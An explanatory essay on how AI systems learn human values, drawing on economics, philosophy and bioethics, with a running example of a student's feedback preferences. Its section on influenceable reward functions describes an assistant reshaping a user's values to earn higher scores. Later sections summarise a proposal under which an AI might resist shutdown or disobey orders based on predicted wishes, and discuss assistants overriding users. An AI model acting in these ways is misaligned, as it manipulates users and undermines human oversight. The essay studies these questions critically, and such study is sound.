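Economists and philosophers debated this question long before AI researchers did. Many economists assumed that people's choices reveal their preferences and that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that people also act from commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's pain upsets her acts from sympathy, and will feel better afterwards. Someone else may make the same choice from commitment, because she thinks it right, even though she expects to be worse off for it.

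Suppose Maya spends Friday evening reading a classmate's dull draft because she promised to. A learner that equates choice with preference will record that she prefers dull drafts to an evening out, and it may offer her more of them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint, citing Sen. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the record of her choices looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure.

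Sen suggested letting people rank whole preference rankings. Maya could then say she would rather have the preferences of someone less afraid of criticism. This keeps the mathematics of orderings but also lets her disagree with her own choices.

Charles Taylor made a related point in *What Is Human Agency?*, an essay from the same period. People choosing between two cakes usually just ask which one attracts them more, but they also judge some of their desires as cowardly, petty or admirable, which Taylor called strong evaluation. If Maya thinks her wish for comfort is cowardly, that judgement differs from a second, stronger desire because she may give in to the wish and still think it a poor reason for choosing a comment. A reward function that adds comfort to candour gives the wish some weight however she judges it, so a strong enough wish will outweigh candour.

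### Values that have no common scale

A single scale also requires that, for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

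A small improvement to one option shows the difference between a gap in someone's preferences and a tie. Suppose that one day Maya can't say whether she would rather have a frank comment that would improve her essay or a gentle one that would encourage her to keep writing. Someone then improves the frank comment by also marking a typing error. If the two comments had been tied, the improved one would now be better than the gentle one, but Maya still can't choose. No assignment of numbers can represent this, because if the frank and gentle comments have the same number, any number higher than the frank comment's is also higher than the gentle comment's.

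A learner that still fits numbers to her choices will distort what she thinks. Suppose she compares each pair 100 times. She picks the improved frank comment over the plain one 95 times, and in every other pair she picks each comment about half the time.

| Comparison | Maya's choices | Best-fitting Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Improved frank over plain frank | 95% | 79% |
| Improved frank over gentle | 50% | 66% |
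| Gentle over plain frank | 50% | 66% |

The model invents two preferences that she doesn't have and weakens the one she does.

Some theorists reply that a rational person can't have such gaps in their preferences. A trader could offer Maya the gentle comment in exchange for the improved frank one, and none of her preferences would rule out accepting. He could then offer the plain frank comment for the gentle one, leaving her with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that show how to avoid this. Maya only has to refuse any offer that is worse than something she has already given up, so she would keep the gentle comment.

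Maya also has to pick something in the end, but her choice need not reveal a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options separately by each of their values, weigh those values against each other as far as they can in that situation, and then decide. A learner built this way could keep separate scores for candour, encouragement and detail, and count one comment as better only if it is at least as good on all three. It would then rank the improved frank comment above the plain one and leave both unranked against the gentle one. When comments are unranked, the assistant could ask her. An assistant that acts on one invented number would push her steadily towards one option before she had formed a view.

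### Losing the link between ends and means

A preference ordering also doesn't record which things a person wants as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can represent that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A learner that observes her getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

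He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome from what the person believes it will lead to:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself. The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the expected value connected with x if o doesn't happen.

Suppose the sting of frank comments is worth −1 to Maya, but she thinks they raise the chance of a good essay from 50 to 70 per cent. If a good essay is worth 10 to her and a poor one nothing, their impact on the essay's expected value is 7 − 5 = 2, and frank comments are worth +1 overall. Once she has handed in the final version, the comments can no longer improve it, so their impact falls to zero and they are worth −1. A learner that stored only the +1 would keep sending them.

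De Font-Reaulx thinks such links also explain how people predict values they have never observed. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. A learner could use the same reasoning to predict what people would think of new technologies or unprecedented catastrophes.

This is a philosophical argument, and he reports no experiment. The proposal still gives each outcome a single number, so it doesn't address preferential gaps. It also covers only reasons based on consequences. If Maya wants frankness because being frank with someone is a way of respecting them, the respect is part of making the frank comment, not a later effect whose probability she could estimate.

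### Does a reward function need to contain reasons?

A defender of reward functions can accept most of this and deny that it matters, because the function only has to rank outcomes correctly. If Maya's reasons affect what she would choose, the effect will appear somewhere in her choices, and a rich enough function can reproduce it. For example, it could score frank comments +1 on a draft and −1 on a finished essay. The assistant would then act just as it would if it understood why she wanted them.

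Critics sometimes underrate this reply. A function that scores each moment separately can represent keeping a promise if the designer includes the promise in the description of the moment, though a common complaint is that it can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward scale is often adequate for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people usually know how they would trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The route recommendations that Google Maps inferred from drivers' journeys are a good example.

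The reply runs into trouble when the learner has to go beyond the comparisons it has seen. Two quite different reasons could lie behind Maya's preference for frankness:

| Why she wants frank comments | Comments on an essay due next week | Comments on a speech she gives in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| They help her improve the text | Frank | Gentle, because she has no time to revise |
| They show that the reader takes her seriously | Frank | Frank |

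However many comparisons the learner collects between comments on unfinished essays, they would fit both reasons. It could also collect comparisons about speeches, but it can't cover every kind of situation, because just twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation allow more than a million combinations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that storing people's preferences as a full list of comparisons would take up an enormous amount of space and give little guidance in a new situation.

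Real reward models generalise from patterns in text rather than storing lists. One built on a language model may well favour gentle feedback an hour before a speech, because people have written a lot about when criticism is unwelcome. But it would then be relying on the most common reason for wanting frankness, and Maya's reason might be the other one. She could clear this up by explaining her reason in a sentence.

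A preference ranking can be consistent with a person's reasons without recording them, as long as it covers the situations the assistant will meet or accounts for every fact that would change the person's mind. A general-purpose assistant that works with someone for years can't count on either condition.

### Thick models of value

Designers can write down the reasons behind values, and companies already give language models written principles. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and don't think it is enough. Suppose a system is instructed to "be helpful to users" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts without answering. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the system may interpret it differently each time. Free text can also include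 slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a group more than a personal value.

They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, without dictating which values people should hold. They compare these rules to a grammar, which constrains sentences but leaves open what people say. A designer could build in such rules in four ways:

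- Restrict what a value can be about. One version admits only things that are part of living well, so "acquiring wealth" would not qualify.
- Require a connection to practice, for instance that a community really follows a norm or that someone arrived at a value by facing a moral situation.
- Test whether it serves a basic function. Honesty, for example, remains useful from many people's points of view and in many contexts.
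- Require a new value to improve on an older one, perhaps by correcting an omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which draws partly on Taylor's work. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people first preferred a reply that told her not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult mentors with more life experience and connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89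 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

For Maya, such a record might list what she looks for in a frank comment: whether the reader means it, whether it addresses the argument, and whether she could act on it. She could read and correct the list.

The 89 per cent figure is about fairness, though. It doesn't show that the graph captured what participants cared about, or that a model trained on it would behave better. The method doesn't cover using the winning values to produce or select replies. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their open questions include whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent, and how to tell real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation. An interviewer that leads people from a slogan to a gentler consideration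 could be helping them think or manipulating them.

A rule about what counts as a value can also exclude something a person says she values. If Maya wants frank criticism only because it improves her essays, a rule that counts only parts of living well as values would exclude it as a mere means. This again redescribes what she said, although she can at least dispute the rule.

### What alignment papers mean by values

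Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how common the preferentist approach is. They started from four influential papers, including the 2017 study that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment, and two of the researchers read each one.

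| What the papers did | Share of papers | How often two readers agreed on this question |
|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Described values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% |

The top three rows are reasonably solid. The last two are not, because readers agreed on them only about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins. Only 3 per cent of papers counted as giving a thick description, but that figure comes from the same unreliable question. Smart and colleagues don't claim to have developed an objective survey, and they note that the readers judged the papers by different criteria.

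The choice of starting papers also favours the result. All four helped to establish training on human feedback, so most papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The review gives good evidence about that line of research up to 2024 but much weaker evidence about the whole field. Researchers may also use a reward function only as a convenient tool, without believing that values are nothing more than preferences.

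### When the person changes

Even a complete record of Maya's reasons could go out of date. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several ways preferences change. People learn new facts, find out what they enjoy, reconsider what matters, or take up an art form to learn to appreciate it. They also adapt to what is available, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. If Maya's college only offered gentle comments, she might stop wanting anything else.

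An AI system could allow for some of these changes by aiming at what a person would want with better information or after more thought. That works if the person has settled values and is only discovering how to pursue them. The formula in Miriam's case allows for this, since a new belief about vaccines would change what she wants without changing her wish to avoid the flu. But people rarely divide their values neatly into basic aims and means, which weakens the argument that all apparent changes in values are really changes in beliefs about how to achieve basic aims. If Maya takes up poetry and comes to care about ambiguity more than clarity, she need not have been mistaken before, so better information would not settle whether the assistant should follow her old values or her new ones.

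### Value capture

Recording a value can change it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with her friends John and Shelley. She had been looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit goals.

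Value capture occurs when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and comes to reason mainly with that version. Nguyen's other examples include grade averages, citation rates and likes on social media. He thinks people are vulnerable because a clear number is so easy to use, both in reasoning and in justifying themselves to others. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he extends the idea to values that are still developing, as a student's often are.

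Nguyen objects to more than the number's inaccuracy. People normally adjust how they express their values in light of their own experience. In value capture, he argues, we "buy our values off the rack" and leave that adjustment to whoever designed the measure.

A related argument is that people may find the simpler version hard to give up because their values guide their attention, and an explicit measure sharply defines what deserves it. Students who concentrate on their grade average may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which the average leaves out. They then have fewer experiences that might show them what is missing. An AI system that pursues the same measure more efficiently could make this worse. For instance, a program that screens job applications by fixed criteria will pass over the unusual candidate who might have led a human recruiter to rethink those criteria.

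Suppose the assistant shows Maya a frankness score based on the number of faults each comment names. At first, the score matches her own sorting on 80 comments out of 100. Six months later, she sorts the same 100 again and it matches on 95. The score hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from changes in how Maya sorts, though the designers might report it as a more accurate measure. She may have learned to notice faults, or the score may have replaced her own idea of frankness. To find out, the designers would need to ask her why she now sorts those comments differently.

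The holiday story is an anecdote, and Nguyen says he is guessing that John and Shelley never consciously decided to value steps so highly. The mechanism is plausible, but a philosophical account with familiar examples doesn't establish how often value capture happens, how long it lasts, or whether a value learner's hidden reward function could cause it. A measure can capture people's values only if it reaches them in some form, as a displayed score does.

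### Rewards that a system can influence

A hidden reward function could also affect people through the behaviour it produces. Carroll, one of the critics of preferentism, and other colleagues formally described this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every step. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The system's actions can change θ, and the same person can score the same event differently when θ changes.

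Suppose Maya values frankness at first, scoring a frank comment +1 and a gentle one −1. A single gentle comment changes her, after which she scores gentle comments +2 and frank ones −2. The assistant will send her ten comments.

| What the assistant does | Total of her scores at the time | Total by her original values | Total by her changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always frank | 10 | 10 | −20 |
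| Always gentle | 17 | −10 | 20 |
| Sends no comments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant trained to maximise the scores Maya gives at the time will send gentle comments. She gives one bad score, but the comments make her easier to please, and she then gives nine very good ones. This can happen even if the designers never intended to change her.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, summarise Carroll and colleagues' conclusions about existing methods. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early values that people reveal in demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours their later evaluations, and systems that maximise engagement favour whatever holds their attention now. Choosing a method therefore means choosing which version of the person counts. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that allows only policies that every version of the person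 would rate at least as good as doing nothing. In Maya's table, the only policy that passes is sending no comments. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend it.

Making the reward depend on context doesn't remove the incentive to influence the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward function changes with the user's instructions. If it also aims to maximize its total reward over time, it has a reason to persuade the user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. They suggest building systems that have preferences within each context but none between contexts, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

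These results show what training would encourage a system to do if the system could change people's values and was rewarded for doing so, but they don't show that current assistants do it. The evidence Kanwal and Tran collect on real systems is about effects that are easier to measure. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people randomly assigned to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

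Both experiments show that a platform can affect people, but neither measured lasting changes in what they valued or involved a system designed to learn their values. The two-year follow-up to PRISM is more relevant. It found that people's stated wishes for AI were fairly stable, which is some evidence against rapid change but can't rule out slower or subtler effects.

### Setting limits on influence

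Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that influence isn't bad in itself. Their model tracks a person's preferences and beliefs alongside the state of the world, and lets all three change with what the system does and how it presents information. The system may try to improve the person's well-being only within five limits:

- It should not set her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against each other more than a set amount.
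- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Asking Maya to judge the comments afterwards is a weak safeguard by itself. If she received only gentle comments, she would endorse them, because they would have changed the values she judges by. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases, but its result depends on what designers compare the assistant with. Suppose Maya starts the term preferring frankness to gentleness by 1 and ends it preferring gentleness by 0.5. With no comments at all, her preference would have stayed the same, so the assistant has moved her by 1.5. With a human tutor, she would have ended the term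 preferring frankness by 0.5, so the difference is only 1. If the limit is 1.2, the assistant fails the first comparison and passes the second.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, saying that the right comparison varies and that in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that comparing a person with how she would have developed alone is a poor guide if she was heading towards addiction or had adapted to discrimination. They criticise *Full-Stack Alignment* as "largely descriptive", but they report no experiment themselves and leave open how to measure each of their five limits and where to set them. Someone would still have to decide which changes in Maya count as her own.

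## When may a learner set aside what a person says?

Suppose a man tells his banking assistant to move his savings to a new account because a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team advised it. The assistant can see that the account belongs to a swindler. The man's instruction is clear and the money is his, but he wants to keep it safe, and following the instruction would give it to the swindler.

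A learner has the strongest case for setting aside what a person says when it conflicts with that person's own aims. A gambler who bans himself from a casino wants the doorman to turn him away even if he later begs to come in. Other people repeat demands that someone has flattered or pressured them into. An assistant that always obeyed would be of little use to people in either situation.

When a person's statements conflict with a learner's estimate of her values, the learner can always attribute the conflict to her being misinformed, tempted or manipulated. Its designers need a way to distinguish her errors from mere disagreement with that estimate.

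### Removing the errors from people's choices

Economists encountered this problem when experiments showed that choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, although both groups would leave with either a mug or cash.

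Many economists respond by trying to recover the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudging", say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a choice as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

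One method that Infante and colleagues discuss works much like a value learner. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once answered a survey about risky treatments and answered inconsistently. The doctor proceeds in three steps:

1. She fits a psychological model to the answers. It allows for people's tendency to misweigh probabilities and to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.
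2. She resets both tendencies to the values that a perfectly rational chooser would have.
3. She picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

An analyst who applied the second step to the mugs would treat the dislike of losing one as the error and put the true value at about $3.12. But perhaps people notice what a mug is worth to them only when they are about to part with it, and the lower figure is the mistake. The experiment does not show which figure is wrong.

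If a learner attributes Maya's clicks on gentle comments to temptation and infers that she prefers frank ones, it purifies her clicks but doesn't override her, because its conclusion agrees with what she said. It would override her if it purified her statement instead, for example by inferring that she asks for frankness only to seem serious and sending her gentle comments.

### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

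Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the inner agent's consistent preferences, and the economist tries to see through it. They argue that there is no psychological evidence for such an agent. For example, people in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever is displayed prominently, because the display affects what they attend to and so how much weight they give to taste or health. This explains why they choose cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is, and calling one of these distributions of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

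Infante and colleagues reject the defence that the inner agent is only a way of asking what someone would choose without any errors. They argue that removing every error could leave the person's choices as inconsistent as before. Their example is a customer called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, who knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If no reasoning settles how much health is worth a given pleasure, the SuperReasoner makes no mistake by following his inclination, which depends on the display just as Joe's does.

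They accept that some mistakes are clear. Households sometimes buy electricity from one supplier when a rival sells exactly the same product for less, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. The man on the phone with the swindler is making a similarly clear mistake, because anyone can check who owns the account.

Hausman replied that we can often identify someone's true preference without imagining an inner agent. If a man cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, health evidently matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, extend the example. Joe regrets eating cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit instead. One could ask Joe which setting brings out his true self, but his answer may depend on where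 he is when asked.

That answer works because Joe regrets both bingeing and abstaining. Someone who regrets every binge and never regrets abstaining gives a learner much better evidence, though not proof.

Another defence, which doesn't assume a hidden reasoning process, defines a person's purified preferences as those of the most similar version of her whose attitudes are consistent with one another. Suppose Maya intends to improve her essay and believes she needs frank comments to do so, but tonight wants gentle ones. She could become consistent by giving up the want, the belief or the intention. Each option changes one attitude, so similarity alone isn't enough to select one, and whoever purifies her preferences has to choose.

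*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends a more cautious method, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It takes people's ends as given and corrects only their judgements about means. The analyst discards a choice only when there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood her options. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it contains no meat. Based on the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If she picks whichever of chocolate and a banana is at the front, the analyst doesn't conclude that either is better for her.

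Thoma thinks this respects people because the burden of proof for not deferring to them should be high. A learner that followed the method could correct Alice's belief about the bakery, but it would have no basis for judging whether Maya should trade comfort for candour, so it would follow her request by default. The method still depends on separating ends from means, which is hard when someone values candour partly for its own sake.

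Economists still disagree about how much of behavioral welfare economics needs to assume an inner agent. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers criticisms that Robert Sugden developed in a book. Sugden maintains that most of the field relies on a model of the person that has no basis in psychology.

Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest description of the doctor's method. She has to choose some treatment, so she may tidy the patient's answers to fit her model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. Similarly, an economist who studies where unemployed people live may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. Designers could defend a reward function in the same way, as a convenient summary of untidy behaviour, but that would give them no grounds for telling Maya that she is wrong.

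### What would people want if they knew more?

Purification only removes errors, while more ambitious accounts also add knowledge and ability, and are based on what the improved person would want. The best-known example in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes where they agreed. The proposal is attractive because designers would not have to write down the right values and could avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent.

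Trott (2024), in the forum post *Alignment*, suggests giving an AI the goal of doing what one chosen person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. The goal refers to the person as they were before the AI became superhuman, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating them afterwards. Trott's answer to whether such an AI would resist being turned off is "Maybe", depending on what it thinks the earlier person would have wanted. The AI could therefore disobey the person's order if it predicts that their earlier self, after careful thought, would have wanted something else.

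Designers bring their own standards into such a forecast when they choose what the improved person knows. Thoma points out that someone who already had all publicly available information might have no desire to read or learn, which is no evidence about whether an ignorant person should read. Similarly, if Maya already knew every flaw in her essay, she would not want comments. If designers give her only some of the facts, they have to choose which ones. She might want gentle comments after meeting fifty students who gave up writing because of harsh criticism, and frank ones after meeting fifty whose work it improved, and both groups could be real.

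Designers also have to decide which changes would make Maya a better judge. A commenter on Trott's post cites Richard Ngo's objection that there is no canonical way to scale up a human being. Maya may want frankness if the designers make her braver, but encouragement if they make her more forgiving of her own weaknesses. Yudkowsky leaves this choice partly to people's wishes about who they want to be, but those wishes may vary with the setting, as Joe's idea of his true self did.

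An extrapolation of what a person would think after more reflection also has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point can change the result. Suppose Maya would favour frankness after a day's thought, gentleness after a month's and frankness again after a year's. An assistant that stopped the simulation at a month would choose gentleness and override her. Two extrapolations of the same person might also end differently, because the order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, can affect which arguments they come to trust. Another commenter guesses that the result would be fairly stable for a person twice as clever who thought for ten times as long, but that it might never settle if the process ran without limit. He recommends stopping at a moderately superhuman level. Nobody has run such an extrapolation, so there is no evidence about when the result would stop being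 stable.

A third commenter argues that the lack of a single answer matters less than critics suppose, because an AI could pick at random among the many futures people would love and still serve them very well. This is a good argument that extrapolation could lead to a good future, but it gives little support for overriding what a person says. If several extrapolations of Maya are equally acceptable, and one of them agrees with her request, the assistant has no reason to act on a different one.

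### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors often have to act on an inferred preference because the patient can't state one. By one estimate, surrogates, often relatives, make as many as 70 per cent of treatment decisions near the end of life. They are meant to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement.

Surrogates find it difficult to predict what a patient would choose. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions, and found that surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. When neither treatment is clearly better on medical grounds, surrogates do only slightly better than guessing. Many also find the responsibility distressing.

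Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the preferences of people similar to her in characteristics such as age, sex, religion, attitude to risk and past treatment decisions. A version that used only a few characteristics was about as accurate as surrogates, which gives some reason to hope that a fuller one would do better.

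Most patients seem to like the idea. In a large survey, respondents considered a predictor that made surrogates more accurate:

| How the predictor should be used | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give the prediction to the family | 54% |
| Follow the prediction unless the family objects | 18% |
| Follow the prediction even if the family objects | 7% |
| Do not use it | 15% |

Very few people wanted the prediction to settle the matter. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients like Ruth, who is unconscious, would refuse a ventilator. A rule that withheld it from all of them would be wrong for three in ten. Now suppose Ruth's niece remembers her saying that she would want every chance, and that people who would accept a ventilator are four times as likely to say this as people who would refuse one. The probability that Ruth would accept it then rises from 30 to 63 per cent. A single remembered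 remark can therefore reverse the prediction, which is a good reason to keep relatives involved.

The modeller's choices can also reverse the prediction. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses a patient with nobody to speak for him, and asks which facts a predictor should include and how it should weigh them. Several answers may be reasonable. If one reasonable model puts the chance that he would refuse treatment at 55 per cent and another puts it at 45, the choice of model in effect decides whether he is treated.

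The philosopher Stephen John has a different worry, which applies even to an accurate predictor. He imagines Jane, an elderly woman who has always been an observant Catholic. Jane would regard her religion, but not her age, as a reason to choose one treatment over another. A predictor would use both if both were informative. John thinks respecting her means deciding on grounds that fit how she sees herself.

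Defenders answer that the predictor uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason to treat her a certain way. They compare it to a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by guessing your medical preferences. You would probably want your spouse to use whatever clues worked, including ones you would never use yourself.

The comparison is persuasive for people who care only about getting the right treatment. Defenders also consider a harder case, in which a patient named Tilquin did not want her place of birth to influence decisions about her care. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of matching her choice if it uses that fact, and only 55 per cent if it doesn't. They say that using it serves her autonomy because she is more likely to get the treatment she wants, though it goes against her wishes about how the decision is made. But those wishes were also a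 considered judgement about her own care. Setting them aside for accuracy overrides that judgement, even though it may get her the treatment she would have chosen.

A further objection comes from law. If one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in a town, many legal scholars think a court should not hold it liable for an accident on that figure alone. Defenders of the predictor reply that a defendant starts with a presumption of innocence or non-liability. They say the predictor is for cases in which nobody knows what the patient wanted and neither treatment is the default, so there is no presumption for the statistics to overcome. This reply doesn't apply to Maya, because her request for frank comments creates a presumption.

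Bioethicists have since proposed a personalised predictor, in which a language model learns from the patient's own writing and records. It could take account of Jane's faith as she described it, which partly answers John's objection. But its prediction might still rely on a phrase that is merely common among people her age. Some critics deny that a digital twin can respect a patient's autonomy at all, and Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argue in *Keeping the humans in the loop* that human surrogates remain necessary alongside it. Even an accurate prediction is not a decision the patient has made, and she can't take it back.

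### Whose judgement is the learner acting on?

In a 2000 article, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin described paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because one thinks one's own is better. Someone can be paternalistic without using force or being wrong about the outcome. For example, an assistant is paternalistic if it refuses to draft Maya's essay because it thinks the struggle will do her good, but not if it refuses because her college forbids it.

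A defender of override can say that the learner acts on Maya's deeper judgement, not its own. To help test that claim, we can ask whether she consented in advance, whether her error is an error by her own standards, and whether she can object.

A gambler who asks a casino to ban him gives prior consent to being turned away. The doorman who later stops him is carrying out the gambler's own decision, so the doorman doesn't have to believe that he knows better. This kind of consent has to be specific. Someone who accepts terms of service that allow an assistant to "act in your best interests" has not decided what it should do in any particular situation.

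Consent also carries less weight if the person has learned to expect too little. When people fit their preferences to their limited options, philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer at a brick kiln who was paid less than the men and accepted this as the way things were. She might have agreed in advance to almost any arrangement that kept her wages low.

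The second condition, that the person must be mistaken by their own standards, rules out many unwelcome corrections. The swindler's victim meets it, since he wants to keep his savings. But if Jayamma's own standards approve of the pay gap, a learner bound by them can't call her acceptance a mistake. Anyone who does is applying a standard of fairness that she doesn't hold, though it may be correct.

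Outsiders can also misjudge which preferences are adaptive. Uma Narayan discusses women who veil in communities that expect it, and argues that many understand the practice's drawbacks and benefits and have chosen the best option open to them, rather than being dupes or prisoners. A learner that discounted their statements as the product of oppression would miss that reasoning. Helping people usually doesn't require discounting what they say. For example, an employer could offer Jayamma equal pay without anyone first having to decide whether she really wanted it.

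A learner also has to infer what a person's standards are, and it can't tell from her choices alone which acts were errors. It could therefore meet the second condition by misreading her, which is why the chance to object matters. The bank's assistant could hold the transfer for a day and tell the account holder. If he then proved that the receiving account was his daughter's, the delay would have done him little harm. An unconscious patient can't object, so someone who knows her has to be able to object for her.

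Four things that Maya's assistant might do show how the conditions work together.

| What the assistant does | Did she consent? | An error by her own standards? | Can she object in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends frank comments before a deadline although she now asks for gentle ones, because in September she told it to ignore such requests | Yes | Yes, she called them lapses | Yes, if she can cancel the arrangement |
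| Sends a gentle comment because it infers that she values encouragement | No | Unclear | No, she has already read it |
| Checks her bibliography although she told it not to, because she wrongly thinks it carries no marks | No | Yes, she wants a good mark | Yes, if it tells her first |
| Sends gentle comments because it thinks a harsh school taught her to want frankness | No | No | No, she has already read them |

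A new request normally replaces an old one, but Maya's September instruction covered exactly the kind of request she is now making. The assistant can follow that instruction without substituting its own judgement for hers. It should still let her end the arrangement, perhaps by confirming the next morning that she has changed her mind. Otherwise, a passing resolution could bind her for years.

The assistant has much weaker grounds for the gentle comment. Maya does value encouragement, but she has never said that it should come before candour on the night before a deadline. The assistant made that trade-off for her when it could have asked first, and admitting this in a note doesn't undo the effect of reading the comment.

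In the bibliography example, the assistant is right about the facts and about what she wants. But, as with Alice and the bakery, it can tell her and let her choose again. The assistant would be justified in going against her instruction only if it couldn't reach her before the deadline, and then it should make changes she can undo.

The theory about her school could be true, and Maya might be glad to hear it, so the assistant may put it to her as a question. If she considers it and still wants frank comments, the assistant has no remaining grounds for sending gentle ones, because where a preference came from doesn't show that it is a mistake.

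## Can the person correct or overrule the model made of them?

Maya can object to a gentle comment before it is sent only if her assistant checks with her first. A designer could require it to check. But in an assistance game, where a machine serves a person without knowing exactly what she values, the machine seems to have an incentive to check even without such a rule. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine has that incentive.

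### Why an uncertain machine asks

In their game, a robot is considering a single action. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the human. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

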